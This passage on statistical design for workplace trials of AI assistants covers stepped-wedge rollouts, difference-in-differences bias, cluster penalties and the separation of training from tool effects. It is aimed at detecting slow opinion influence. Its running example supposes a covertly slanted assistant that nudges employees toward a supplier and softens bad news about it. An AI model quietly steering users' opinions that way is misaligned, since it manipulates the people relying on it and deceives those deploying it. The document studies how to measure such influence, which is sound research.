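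Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this kind of test to reach their conclusion about the AI label. They set the limits at 3.7 points in either direction, and the 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08. Those limits were sensible for judging whether a label protects people from a chatbot that moves them by 12.6 points. But 3.7 points is 0.15 SD, which is larger than nearly all the slow effects in this field. If researchers used the same limits in a trial of ambient influence, they could dismiss a shift of 0.10 SD as negligible.

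The limit should come from a decision that depends on the result. For example, a firm might work out how far opinions would have to move before some contracts went to a different supplier. The required sample is often larger than researchers hoped. If the assistant has no effect, and the correlation is again 0.8, they need about 2,500 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.05 SD in either direction. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, they need about 17,400 per group, because the trial then has to distinguish 0.034 from 0.05. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.3 SD and estimated one of 0.10 SD. That estimate may be exaggerated, as any significant result can be when the trial is small for the effect it finds.

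### What pre-registration cannot repair

Publishing a plan in advance doesn't make it a good plan. If it names "attitudes to suppliers" as the main outcome without listing the questions, the researchers can still choose among them later. If it names the wrong outcome, the trial will give a credible answer to the wrong question. Kalla pre-registered his trial, but the pre-registration doesn't show how many people in the covert group ever raised the policy.

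A pre-registered plan also cannot recover the answers of people who drop out. It can commit researchers to reporting Lee's bounds, which prevents them from choosing a more flattering method after the fact, but the width of those bounds still depends on the dropout. The one-day group in the deactivation trial lost 82 people before the final survey, so their loneliness scores from that survey would be missing under any analysis plan.

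## Staggered rollouts with growing effects

In a staggered rollout, teams get access to the assistant at different dates, and the teams still waiting serve as the control group for those that have started. Many firms would agree to this because they have to train people in batches anyway, though few would withhold a useful assistant from half their staff for a year. If a lottery sets the dates and every team eventually gets access, the rollout is a stepped-wedge trial. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) recommends this design when it seems unethical to deny some groups the treatment altogether, or impossible to start everywhere at once.

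Suppose the purchasing firm has 40 teams of 50 people and randomly divides the teams into four groups of ten. Everyone rates the supplier at the end of each month. The table shows how many months of access each group has had by each rating.

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
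| Group D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns show calendar time, the date of each survey. The numbers in the cells show exposure time, how long a team has had access to the assistant. If the supplier raises its prices in March, all 40 teams may rate it lower that month, regardless of exposure time. But if each conversation with the assistant shifts opinions a little, and part of each shift lasts, the assistant's effect depends on exposure time. In April, employees in group A have had three months of conversations, while those in group C have had only one.

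Researchers can write this as a model of each team's average rating:

rating = team level + calendar-month level + effect of months of access + error.

The team level accounts for lasting differences between teams, such as those that arise because one team buys the supplier's best product. The calendar-month level accounts for everything that affects all teams in the same month, such as the price rise. The effect of access is zero before a team starts and can then vary with the number of months since it started.

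In 2007, Hussey and Hughes proposed a simpler version that became a common way to analyse stepped-wedge trials. It has the same team and month levels but only one effect, which appears in full as soon as a team starts and never changes. Kenny and colleagues consider this reasonable for something like a surgical safety checklist, which can work from the first day. Researchers studying slow influence are looking for an effect that grows, which this model assumes doesn't happen.

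### How a constant effect misleads

Suppose an early team gets the assistant in month 2 of a three-month study and a late team gets it in month 3. The assistant raises a team's rating to 1 point above its starting level in the first month of access and 2 points above it in the second. Nothing else affects the ratings.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 0 | 1 | 2 |
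| Late team | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains a point and the late team does not change. The difference of 1 is the correct effect for the first month of access. Between months 2 and 3, the late team starts using the assistant and gains a point. But the early team, now serving as the control group, also gains a point because the assistant's effect on it is still growing. The difference is 0, as if the assistant had no effect on the late team.

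The standard regression, with a term for each team, a term for each month and one constant effect, averages these two comparisons and estimates an effect of 0.5 points. But the assistant raised ratings by at least 1 point in each of the three team-months with access, and its average effect over them was (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 points.

In this small design, the regression's estimate equals

1.5 × (effect in the first month) − 0.5 × (effect in the second month).

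A larger effect in the second month therefore makes the estimate smaller. If the effect grew to 4 points instead of 2, the regression would give −0.5, and researchers would conclude that the assistant had lowered ratings when it had always raised them. An effect that wears off causes the opposite error. If it were 1 point in the first month and 0 in the second, the estimate would be 1.5, which is higher than the effect in either month.

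Kenny and colleagues derived a formula for these weights in larger trials. Suppose a trial has six start dates, seven monthly surveys and 50 people in each team. Different people answer each month, and answers within a team are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02). The formula gives roughly the following weights.

| Months of access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the estimate | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

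If the assistant's influence grows by 0.01 SD every month, it averages 0.035 SD over the six months and ends at 0.06 SD. The regression estimates 0.008 SD, which is less than the effect after a single month. The error is much less severe if the influence soon reaches a ceiling. With the steady fading of the earlier examples, the true average is 89% of the ceiling and the regression estimates 66%. The method is therefore least accurate when small shifts keep adding up, which is the possibility that most needs testing.

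Kenny and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed two real trials. In one, 12 Australian hospital wards stopped offering weekend health services on different dates. Stays became an estimated 12% longer under a model that assumed a constant effect, and 26% longer on average when the effect could vary with exposure time. In the other trial, clinics in Washington State arranged treatment for infected patients' sexual partners without first examining the partners. The estimated odds of infection were 5% lower under the constant-effect model and 17% higher under the flexible one. Neither result was statistically significant, but a health department that saw only the first might have thought the programme was slightly helpful.

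### Comparing only with teams that are still waiting

The faulty comparison in the example uses the early team as a control group after that team has started. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the standard regression always averages comparisons of this kind. Each compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. To interpret the average as an effect of the treatment, researchers must assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel and that the effect stays constant over time.

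Researchers can fix this by leaving out the faulty comparisons. CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to free software for such analyses, recommends comparing groups that have just started only with groups that have not started yet or never will. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) presents a widely used method for this, which estimates a separate effect for every start date and every month. For example, the effect on group A in March is the change in its ratings since January minus the change in groups C and D, which do not have access yet. If A rose from 60 to 63 while C and D rose from 60 to 61, the effect is 2 points. Researchers can then average the effects after one month of access, after two months, and so on, to see whether the influence grows.

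In the two-team example, this method gives the correct effect of 1 point in month 2. It gives no estimate for month 3, because no team is still waiting for access by then. Kenny and colleagues can also estimate the effect in month 3, because they keep a single regression but give it a separate effect for each length of access. The late team gained 1 point in month 3, and month 2 showed that a first month of access adds 1 point, so none of that gain came from the calendar month itself. The early team's 2 points must therefore be the effect of two months of access.

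This subtraction works only if a first month of access has the same effect in month 3 as it had in month 2. An AI model update can break that assumption. Suppose the developer updates the assistant just before month 3, and the new version raises ratings by 2 points in a team's first month of access instead of 1. The late team gains 2 points. Researchers who expect 1 point from the assistant attribute the other point to other events that month, subtract it from the early team's rating, and underestimate the effect of two months of access by a point. Updating every team on the same day doesn't help, because the effect of a first month of access still depends on when it starts.

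Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, point out that researchers have studied effects that change with calendar time much less than effects that change with exposure time. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (2026) shows that if effects change with both, a stepped-wedge trial cannot identify any effect in its final period, when every team has access. Adding employees would not solve this, because the firm needs either some teams without access in the last month or an assistant that stays the same throughout the trial.

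#### Using the lottery to gain precision

Leaving out comparisons also leaves out data, which makes the estimates less precise. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, recover some of this precision when the start dates are random. For two groups and two surveys, with access starting in between for one of the groups, their estimate is

(difference between the groups after access) − β × (difference between them before access).

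Ordinary difference-in-differences sets β to 1, which subtracts the whole initial difference. But a lottery makes that difference zero on average, so any β gives the right answer on average, and researchers can choose the one that leaves the least noise. For the same reason, researchers running a trial with a single start date adjust for a baseline answer instead of subtracting it. Roth and Sant'Anna extend this adjustment to many start dates.

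They tested the method on a training programme that Chicago's police department introduced to its officers in random order. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Even the smallest of these reductions improves precision about as much as doubling the number of officers would. They could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, whereas the earlier method could rule out only falls of more than 33%.

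The method also requires that nobody responds to the assistant before getting it. An employee who hears in January that her team will start in April might try a chatbot at home to prepare. Her January and February surveys would no longer show her opinion without AI. The firm can reduce this risk by announcing each start date only shortly beforehand.

#### Which average to report

When an effect changes with exposure time, "the average effect" can mean several things. In the two-team example, the average over the three team-months with access is 1.33 points, because two of them are first months. The average over the two lengths of access is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 points. A firm that plans to keep the assistant for years probably cares more about the 2-point effect in the second month of access.

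Comparing teams with and without access in each month also gives more weight to short exposures. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) shows that this comparison understates the average effect across exposure lengths when effects grow. Two firms with identical assistants but different rollout schedules could therefore report different effects. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of 2026 consensus guidelines for trials that randomise groups, notes that unequal exposure arises most often in stepped-wedge trials. The researchers should specify the length of access they want to study in the pre-registered plan, for example the effect on the five-question supplier score after four months.

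### The longest exposures are the hardest to measure

The rollout table provides the least data on long periods of access, which is a problem for a study of slow influence. All four groups reach one month of access, but only group A reaches four. Comparisons with teams still waiting for access end even sooner. Researchers can measure the effect of one month of access in group A in February, B in March and C in April, and the effect of two months in A in March and B in April. They can measure the effect of three months only in A in April, with group D as the control. They have no waiting group to compare with at four months, because D starts in May.

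Continuing the surveys after May helps somewhat, because group B also reaches four months of access in June. In simulations by Kenny and colleagues, one or two extra rounds made estimates of the long-term effect considerably more accurate but barely improved estimates of the average effect. No team is still waiting for access during the extra rounds, so the researchers still have to assume that the effect doesn't depend on the date.

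Researchers could also assume that the effect stops growing after a certain time and combine all the later months. In the Australian hospital trial, assuming no growth after the third period cut the width of the interval for the long-term effect by about half. But if an AI assistant's influence keeps building for a year, assuming that it levels off after three months hides the growth after that point, just as the constant-effect model hides growth from the start.

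A holdout group, which stays without the assistant for the whole study, avoids these assumptions. Suppose the firm divides its 40 teams into five groups of eight and gives the fifth no access until the study ends. In May, researchers can compare group A, which has had four months of access, with teams that have had none. This comparison still works if a model update has changed the effect in the meantime, although the result then describes four months with that sequence of versions. *Inclusion of unexposed clusters improves the precision of fixed effects analysis* (Lee, Yang and Cheung, 2024) found that adding groups without access also made estimates more precise when outcomes were counts or yes-or-no answers, such as whether a contract was renewed.

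The firm has to choose the holdout teams at random rather than withhold AI from the teams whose managers dislike it. If people on the holdout teams used AI privately, the measured effect would shrink, as in any comparison with a group meant to have no AI.

#### Would a simple trial be better?

If the firm is willing to withhold access from some teams for the whole study, it may not need a staggered rollout. It could survey everyone in January, give half the teams access straight away and make the other half wait until the end. Statisticians call this a parallel trial with a baseline. According to *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026), Lee and Cheung compared several designs in 2024 and found that a stepped wedge gives the most precise estimate of the effect in the first period of access. The parallel trial with a baseline usually does better for long-term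 and average effects.

In a staggered trial with five groups of eight teams, the direct comparison after four months has eight teams on each side. A parallel trial of the same 40 teams has 20 on each side, which reduces the standard error by 37%, as much as running the staggered trial with two and a half times as many teams would. A more elaborate analysis of the staggered trial can use some information from the other groups, but only by assuming more about how the effect develops.

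A parallel trial is therefore better for measuring slow influence on opinions, if the firm will accept one. A stepped wedge makes sense when the firm insists that everyone get the assistant within the year, or when it has too few trainers to start half its teams at once. Many firms are in that position, so a staggered rollout with a small holdout group may be the best trial researchers can get.

### Different histories, same assistant

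Google faced a similar problem with advertising. If its search page shows more ads, or worse ones, users may gradually learn to ignore them. But changing the ads also changes how many people click right away, and this effect is often much larger than the learning effect and varies with the season. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that they found it practically impossible to separate the two effects with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead.

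They gave one group of users the new version for about three months while another group kept the old one, then showed both groups the same version. In this final phase, which they call a post-period, the immediate effect was the same for everyone, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. They also compared the groups before the experiment started to check that the random assignment had worked.

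A firm could do the same with a slanted and an unmodified assistant. After six months, everyone gets the unmodified version, and researchers compare the next few supplier choices. Nobody is using the slanted assistant by then, so any remaining gap between the groups means that employees have carried something over from the previous six months. Unlike a test without any AI, this lets people go on working as usual. The firm has to measure quickly, though, because at the rate of fading assumed earlier, about a fifth of any shift disappears in the first week.

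A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. To follow the change while it was happening, Hohnhold and colleagues gave the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day, for that day only, and compared them with users who had seen it for weeks. Both groups saw the same page that day but had different histories. For ten changes to Google's advertising system, the difference between the groups grew quickly at first and then levelled off, following an exponential curve. The model of accumulation produces the same shape when fading is steady, although learning to ignore advertisements is a different process from changing one's mind about a supplier.

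The daily samples need far more people than a firm has. If the purchasing firm drew 100 new employees a week from a control group of 1,000, it would have used up the group in ten weeks. Google had so many users to draw from that hardly anyone saw the new version twice. Its method also identified people by browser cookies, which users can delete, so the people who remained in the long-term group may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the quality of the advertisements predicted whether people clicked more or less afterwards. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years because of these findings.

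A stepped-wedge trial gives groups different histories of use without any extra steps. In May, all four groups in the first table use the same assistant, but group A has used it for four months and group D for one. Because the start dates were random, the difference between A and D shows how much the effect grew between one month of use and four. This comparison needs no waiting team and no assumption about what a first month of access did in February. In the two-team example, the same comparison in month 3 gives the correct growth of 2 − 1 = 1 point. The comparison can't measure the whole effect, because that requires people without the assistant. If the assistant shifted everyone's opinion by 3 points in the first month and no further, A and D would give the same ratings.

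### The price of randomising whole teams

Firms usually introduce software team by team, and researchers may prefer this too, since colleagues in the same office share what they learn. But 50 people in one team provide less information than 50 people chosen from across the firm, because teammates have the same manager, deal with the same deliveries and hear the same complaints, so their opinions tend to be alike. If a lottery gives the assistant to a team that is about to have a bad month with the supplier, that month can affect the opinions of all 50 people.

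In a simple parallel trial, randomising teams of m people instead of individuals multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × c,

where c is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same team. With 50 people per team and a correlation of 0.02, this is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in an office, yet it roughly doubles the number of people needed. If it were 0.05, the trial would need about three and a half times as many.

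To detect Kalla's 0.034 SD effect, a trial that randomises individuals needs about 4,900 people per group if answers to the first survey correlate at 0.8 with later answers. If teammates' answers still correlate at 0.02 after adjustment for the first survey, a trial that randomises teams needs about 9,700 people per group, or 194 teams of 50. The purchasing firm has only 40 teams. With 20 per group, it could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.11 SD, compared with 0.08 SD if it randomised its 2,000 employees individually. In the staggered version with a holdout group, the direct comparison after four months could reliably detect only effects of about 0.17 SD or larger.

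Larger teams don't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.02, a team of 50 provides about as much information as 25 unrelated people, and a department of 500 about as much as 46, so ten times as many surveys provide less than twice the information. The firm would do better to randomise smaller units, such as teams of 10, where the penalty is only 18%.

These figures apply to a parallel trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers also compare each team with itself before it started, which removes the influence of lasting differences between teams. A new manager or a lost shipment in the middle of the study still affects a whole team, so a penalty remains. Researchers have to calculate it for their own rollout schedule.

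With very few teams, even a large estimated effect can be unconvincing. Roth and Sant'Anna test a result by recalculating the estimate for other possible orders of the start dates, which shows how often the lottery would produce one at least as large if the assistant had no effect on anyone. Two teams can start in only two orders, so the p-value can never be below 0.5. Four teams with four start dates have 24 possible orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. A pilot with one department in each step therefore can't establish much, however many people those departments employ.

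### Two rollouts in customer service

The best-known staggered introduction of an AI assistant took place at a large American software company in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied it in *Generative AI at Work*. Their data cover 5,172 customer-support agents, including 1,636 with access to the assistant, which was built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant monitored the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. The effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same.

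The study measured productivity rather than opinion, but it shows how start dates are determined in a real company. Every agent had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people were available to run the sessions. Managers decided when each agent attended, and tried to avoid sending a whole team at once so that customers would not have to wait. The company also had a limited number of licences, so many agents did not get access during the study.

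Agents did not get the assistant at random. Those who later got it were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for such lasting differences by comparing each agent's performance with their own earlier performance, but this doesn't correct for managers choosing agents who were about to improve anyway. As a check, the researchers used the date on which anyone in an agent's team first got access, since managers have less influence over that than over when an individual agent gets it. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems per hour. Both estimates are positive, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what one assumes about the start dates. A small randomised pilot in August 2020 could have helped, but information on its control group was no longer available.

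The newer methods that avoid comparisons with agents who already have access gave similar or somewhat larger effects. This fits an effect that mostly arrives in the first month and changes little afterwards, since treating such an effect as constant is a fair approximation.

Two other findings are closer to slow influence. During software outages that disabled the assistant, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had access, especially those who had used it for longer. The outages were an unplanned version of Google's post-period, since they removed the suggestions and left only what the agents had learned. The agents also came to rely on the assistant more. The third who followed its suggestions least in their first month followed under 20% of them at first, and that share rose over the next five months. Any group chosen for an unusually low first month tends to rise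 later, so part of this may be chance. But the third who followed the most at the start, a little over half of the suggestions, did not fall back as they would have by chance alone. If the purchasing employee's reliance on her assistant grows in the same way, each of its suggestions will influence her more in December than in January.

A second study did test whether start dates were as good as random. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes a company that gave its chat agents an AI tool on many different dates in 2021. The researchers checked whether five characteristics predicted how early an agent started: time with the company, messages per conversation, conversations per day, response time, and whether the agent worked only on chats. None was a statistically significant predictor, and they concluded that the timing did not depend on the agents' characteristics.

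However, agents who worked only on chats started about 29 days earlier than the others, with a 95% interval from 62 days earlier to 5 days later. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a head start of two months.

All the agents in this study had the tool by the end, so the researchers could compare agents who had it only with those still waiting for it. Customers got faster replies and their mood improved during the chats. Both effects appeared immediately and showed no clear trend over the first 30 days. Over longer periods the estimates became erratic, and the estimate for 315 days of access came only from the first agents to start, in January. The researchers suggest that the effects were stable because the tool was easy to use, its developer did not update it during the study, and the company did not change how it assigned chats. They also cite a review by Chiu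 and others that reanalysed more than 30 studies with newer methods and found that the main conclusions generally held.

That is a fair argument against rejecting every older analysis of a staggered rollout. It is weaker for opinions, because there is reason to expect the effects to grow and the tool is likely to change several times a year. The right characteristics to test also depend on the outcome. An agent's response time is sensible for a study of speed. In a study of opinions about a supplier, researchers need to know whether the teams that started early already rated the supplier differently in January, and neither customer-service study collected anything comparable. If the firm assigns the start dates by lot and keeps to them, researchers don't have to rely on such a test.

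## Separating the AI from other changes in the organisation

A lottery for start dates makes the teams that already have the assistant comparable with those still waiting, but other changes at the firm can also affect what employees think of the supplier. During the year of the rollout, the supplier might raise its prices, one team might get a new manager, the developer might update the model, and each team might attend a training day in the week it gets access. Whether researchers can separate the effect of such a change from the assistant's influence depends on which teams it reaches and when.

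### Events unrelated to the rollout

A change that affects every team equally doesn't bias the comparison between teams with and without the assistant. If the supplier raises its prices in June and every team's rating of it falls by 5 points, the difference between the two groups stays the same, whether or not the researchers know about the price rise.

An event that reaches only some teams adds noise. Suppose a lost shipment lowers ratings by 10 points in 4 of the firm's 40 teams while 20 teams have the assistant. If two of the four affected teams have it, the event lowers both groups' averages equally and the comparison is unaffected. If all four do, the average for teams with the assistant falls by 2 points, which would hide a 2-point increase caused by the assistant. Across all possible lottery draws, the typical error is about 1 point, or 0.05 SD if ratings have an SD of 20. Kalla's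 eight weeks of covert argument had a smaller effect than that (0.034 SD), and most firms have more than one such event in a year.

A confidence interval includes the error from events that affect a whole team if researchers calculate it from differences between teams. With very few teams, they can't estimate those differences well. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed three software teams at an IT consulting firm for 13 months as they adopted two AI tools. In a study of that size, an event that shifts one team's ratings by 10 points moves the overall average by more than 3 points. The researchers also interviewed developers, which can reveal that something else happened but not what the team's ratings would have been without it.

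### Changes that arrive with the assistant

A bundled change arrives at the same time as the tool. Suppose each team's training day falls in the week it gets access, and the trainer demonstrates the assistant on the supplier's catalogue. Employees may form a better opinion of the supplier before they have asked the assistant anything. Random start dates don't separate the effect of the training from that of the assistant, because each team's start date also determines when it is trained. Adding more teams wouldn't help either, since every team gets both.

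Workplaces commonly introduce AI tools alongside other changes, such as training. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes a state transport department that introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Employees answered a survey before they received training or access to Copilot, and again in week 8, after they had received both. These two surveys could not have shown whether the training or Copilot changed the employees' answers, even if the department had chosen the participants at random.

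Management can also make further changes after introducing the AI. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that opened an AI assistant to all staff on 1 March 2025. Of the employees studied, 14.8% had sent it a query by the end of March, 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The company also made use mandatory and, from July, set a target of 100 queries. Someone who has to meet a quota may resent the firm, ask pointless questions, or learn to use the assistant well. Any of these could affect their opinions, and a comparison with teams that have neither the assistant nor the quota could not separate the effects of the two.

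### Events that change what the assistant does

Some events reach everyone on the same date but affect people with the assistant differently. Suppose newspapers report in June that the supplier ignored safety rules. Employees without the assistant read the story, while many of those with it ask it for a summary, which opens with the supplier's denial. The ratings below are invented.

| | Before the report | After the report |
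|---|---|---|
| Teams with the assistant | 62 | 55 |
| Teams without it | 60 | 48 |
| Difference | 2 | 7 |

The comparison removes the 12-point fall that would have happened anyway, but the difference between the groups still grows from 2 points to 7. The assistant caused the extra 5 points by softening the bad news, but they are specific to a year with a scandal, so another firm should not expect them. Some of the increase may also come from accumulated influence, because the teams had used the assistant for longer by the second survey. If start dates are staggered, researchers can check this by comparing teams that had used the assistant for one month before the report with teams that had used it for one month afterwards.

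A model update causes a similar problem because it changes the treatment itself. Teams without the assistant can't be used to measure the update's effect, since it never reached them. The change may not even come with a new version number. Within about two weeks of the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice moved from 0.60 to 0.76 points away from neutral on the Princeton judges' seven-point scale, according to CITP Blog's preliminary results. The shift was at least as large with memory off, so personalisation doesn't explain it. Across all questions, the average answer shortened from 731 to 631 words, and the share citing Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, fell from 38% to 10%. As before, the switch to past-tense questions may explain some of this.

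*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a preregistered audit using 7,500 scripted conversations, warns that each system has its own political alignment, which a developer can change between versions without notice. Researchers who test the assistant only around announced updates could miss such a change, so they need to repeat the same questions regularly, such as every week.

Random timing therefore identifies the combined effect of the tool and everything introduced with it, under that year's events and model versions. A firm deciding whether to repeat the rollout elsewhere may want this estimate, but the estimate alone does not show that the assistant's answers changed anyone's opinion.

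### Comparing colleagues at 66 firms

Comparing workers within the same firm accounts well for outside events, but not for changes introduced along with the AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised workplace trial of this kind, which followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for up to six months. Each firm recruited volunteers and gave about half of them Copilot by lottery. Copilot worked inside the Microsoft programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The firms started on different dates between September 2023 and April 2024, but the researchers compared each worker only with colleagues at the same firm over the same months. If a firm announced redundancies or had a busy quarter, both groups experienced it.

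Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from an average of 11.7. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, but they attended more meetings with over eight people, about three extra per worker over 24 weeks. The increase occurred mainly in the first month, and Dillon and colleagues think these meetings were probably Copilot training sessions. If so, the data include the effects of training as well as of the AI, though a few hours of training are unlikely to explain months of reduced email time. Training would be more likely to distort a survey of opinions, because a persuasive trainer can change someone's view in an hour.

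The bundle also seems to have differed between firms. Workers used Copilot in 6.3% of the weeks on average at one firm and in 75% at another. The firm people worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as their previous work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in training or management, which they could not observe. Comparing colleagues gives an average effect across 66 versions of the rollout, so it doesn't remove these differences.

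They also estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. They calculated this by dividing the 1.3 hours by the share of people whom the lottery turned into regular users. This attributes to regular users any time that occasional users saved, and any effect of the training on people who rarely opened Copilot, so the figure is probably too high. The 1.3-hour estimate is biased downwards, though by less, because some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway.

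Dillon and colleagues recorded how people used Microsoft's programs, without seeing the content of any work, and did not design the trial to track general opinions. But with about 3,570 people per group, a trial of this size could have reliably detected an opinion shift of about 0.04 SD, if everyone completed both surveys and the correlation between first and last answers was 0.8. Such a shift would have been the combined effect of Copilot and the training provided with it.

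### Adding comparison groups

To separate the AI's effects from those of other changes introduced with it, researchers need groups that receive only some of the changes. For example, a large firm could randomly assign employees to four groups and survey them after six months.

| Group | Shift in opinion relative to untouched teams |
|---|---|
| No training, no assistant | – |
| Training only | 0.03 SD |
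| Training and a neutral assistant | 0.04 SD |
| Training and a slanted assistant | 0.06 SD |

The assistant's slanted answers account for 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 SD. Having an assistant at all accounts for 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 SD, perhaps because employees now ask it instead of a colleague who dislikes the supplier. The remaining 0.03 SD comes from the training. If the firm had compared only the top and bottom rows, it would have found 0.06 SD and might have attributed all of it to the slanted answers, which caused only a third of it.

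The parts are much harder to detect than the total. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8 and people are assigned individually, the required group sizes are as follows.

| Comparison | Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bundle against nothing | 0.06 SD | 1,570 |
| Training against nothing | 0.03 SD | 6,270 |
| Slanted against neutral assistant | 0.02 SD | 14,100 |
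| Neutral assistant and training against training | 0.01 SD | 56,400 |

The purchasing firm, with 2,000 employees, could just barely detect the effect of the whole bundle if that effect were somewhat larger than in this example. Only several big employers working together, or an AI developer with access to many workplaces, could measure the effects of all the parts.

The split also depends on the order in which the parts are added. The 0.01 SD is the effect of giving a neutral assistant to people who have had the training. If the same assistant shifted untrained people by 0.03 SD, because they check its answers less carefully, there would be no single correct share of the 0.04 SD to assign to it. A further group with the assistant but no training would show whether its effect differs in this way.

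*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) used such a complete design in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. The researchers randomised whether participants had AI help while learning the task and, separately, while doing it. Comparing the four resulting groups let them estimate the AI's effect as a tool, its effect as a trainer, and the effect of both together. In a second study, one group trained without AI, used it for the first 15 cases and diagnosed the last 15 alone, which tested whether using the tool was itself a form of training. An office trial could do the same by having staff make some supplier choices without the assistant.

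A training-only group is awkward in an office, though, because people who spend a day learning to use a tool and then don't get it may be annoyed with the firm or open a chatbot on their phones. A simpler option is to train everyone in the same week and give access later, on dates set by lottery. Because all teams have had the training, comparing those with and without access removes its direct effect. In the example, the estimated effect of the slanted assistant would be 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 SD, which combines its content and its presence. Private use of AI after the training would shrink this estimate.

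### Giving everyone the tool

The cleanest way to test the effect of what the assistant says is to give every employee an assistant on the same terms and randomise only how it answers questions about the supplier. As in the earlier comparison of a slanted with an unmodified assistant, both groups get the same help with their work. They also have the same training, quotas and messages from managers. Employees can't easily tell which group they are in, whereas they would know if the study randomised access to the assistant instead. In the example, the groups differ by 0.02 SD, which is the effect of the slant.

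This design does not measure the other 0.04 SD, because it occurs in both groups. If the training and the presence of an assistant made everyone think better of the supplier, the trial would not detect it. Outside events can still affect the result if they change the slant's effect, as when the safety report prompts more people to ask about the supplier. The measured difference also shrinks if colleagues in different groups discuss the answers they get.

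*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a study outside the workplace, had all participants talk to the same tool, ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice) and the mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice). If a news story about ChatGPT changed everyone's willingness to confide in AI during the study, comparing the topic groups would remove that effect.

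#### The same tool in the morning and the afternoon

Holding the tool constant doesn't help if something else still differs between the groups. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. the same access to Copilot during a one-day training event. They randomly assigned the employees, in 194 pairs, to two conditions, balancing the assignment within each area of the business. Control pairs wrote a plan for adopting AI however they liked. The other pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Later, working alone, the control participants had ordinary Copilot training, while the others learned to treat AI as a "thought partner".

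Pairs following the prescribed routine scored 10.7 out of 22 for their plans, compared with 15.6 for the control pairs. But all the control pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues argue that time of day can't explain the whole gap of 0.81 SD, since known effects of the body clock on performance are about 0.2 to 0.3 SD. They acknowledge that network load or tired organisers may also have made the afternoon different. That matters because 23 of the 62 afternoon pairs with usable records couldn't meet online at all. Running both conditions in each session would have solved the problem, whereas adding more pairs would still have left only one morning and one afternoon to compare.

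The experiment also shows the problem with not surveying people before the treatment begins. Farach and colleagues asked about beliefs only after the first task, when the afternoon group's were already 0.34 SD less favourable. All the questions concerned AI, such as whether it can be a thought partner. The afternoon group's beliefs rose more by the end of the day, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for their lower starting point. The researchers conclude that people were probably recovering from a frustrating first task. They did not preregister the study and, like Dillon and colleagues, did not set out to track general opinions.

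### No rollout has tracked general opinions

Searches up to November 2026 found no study of a workplace rollout that tracked employees' opinions on subjects other than AI and their own work. The closest studies ask people what they think of the tool. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) twice surveyed scientists and administrators at a German research organisation about Copilot's usefulness, reliability and ease of use. The transport department's 16 questions covered usefulness, ease of use, trust and whether people intended to use Copilot.

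Even a randomised trial loses much of its value if the survey leaves out the control group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba. Five months later, the company surveyed only the agents who had been given the AI assistant, asking about the tool and their own performance. Among low performers, 71.2% found the tool helpful, compared with 62.4% of high performers.

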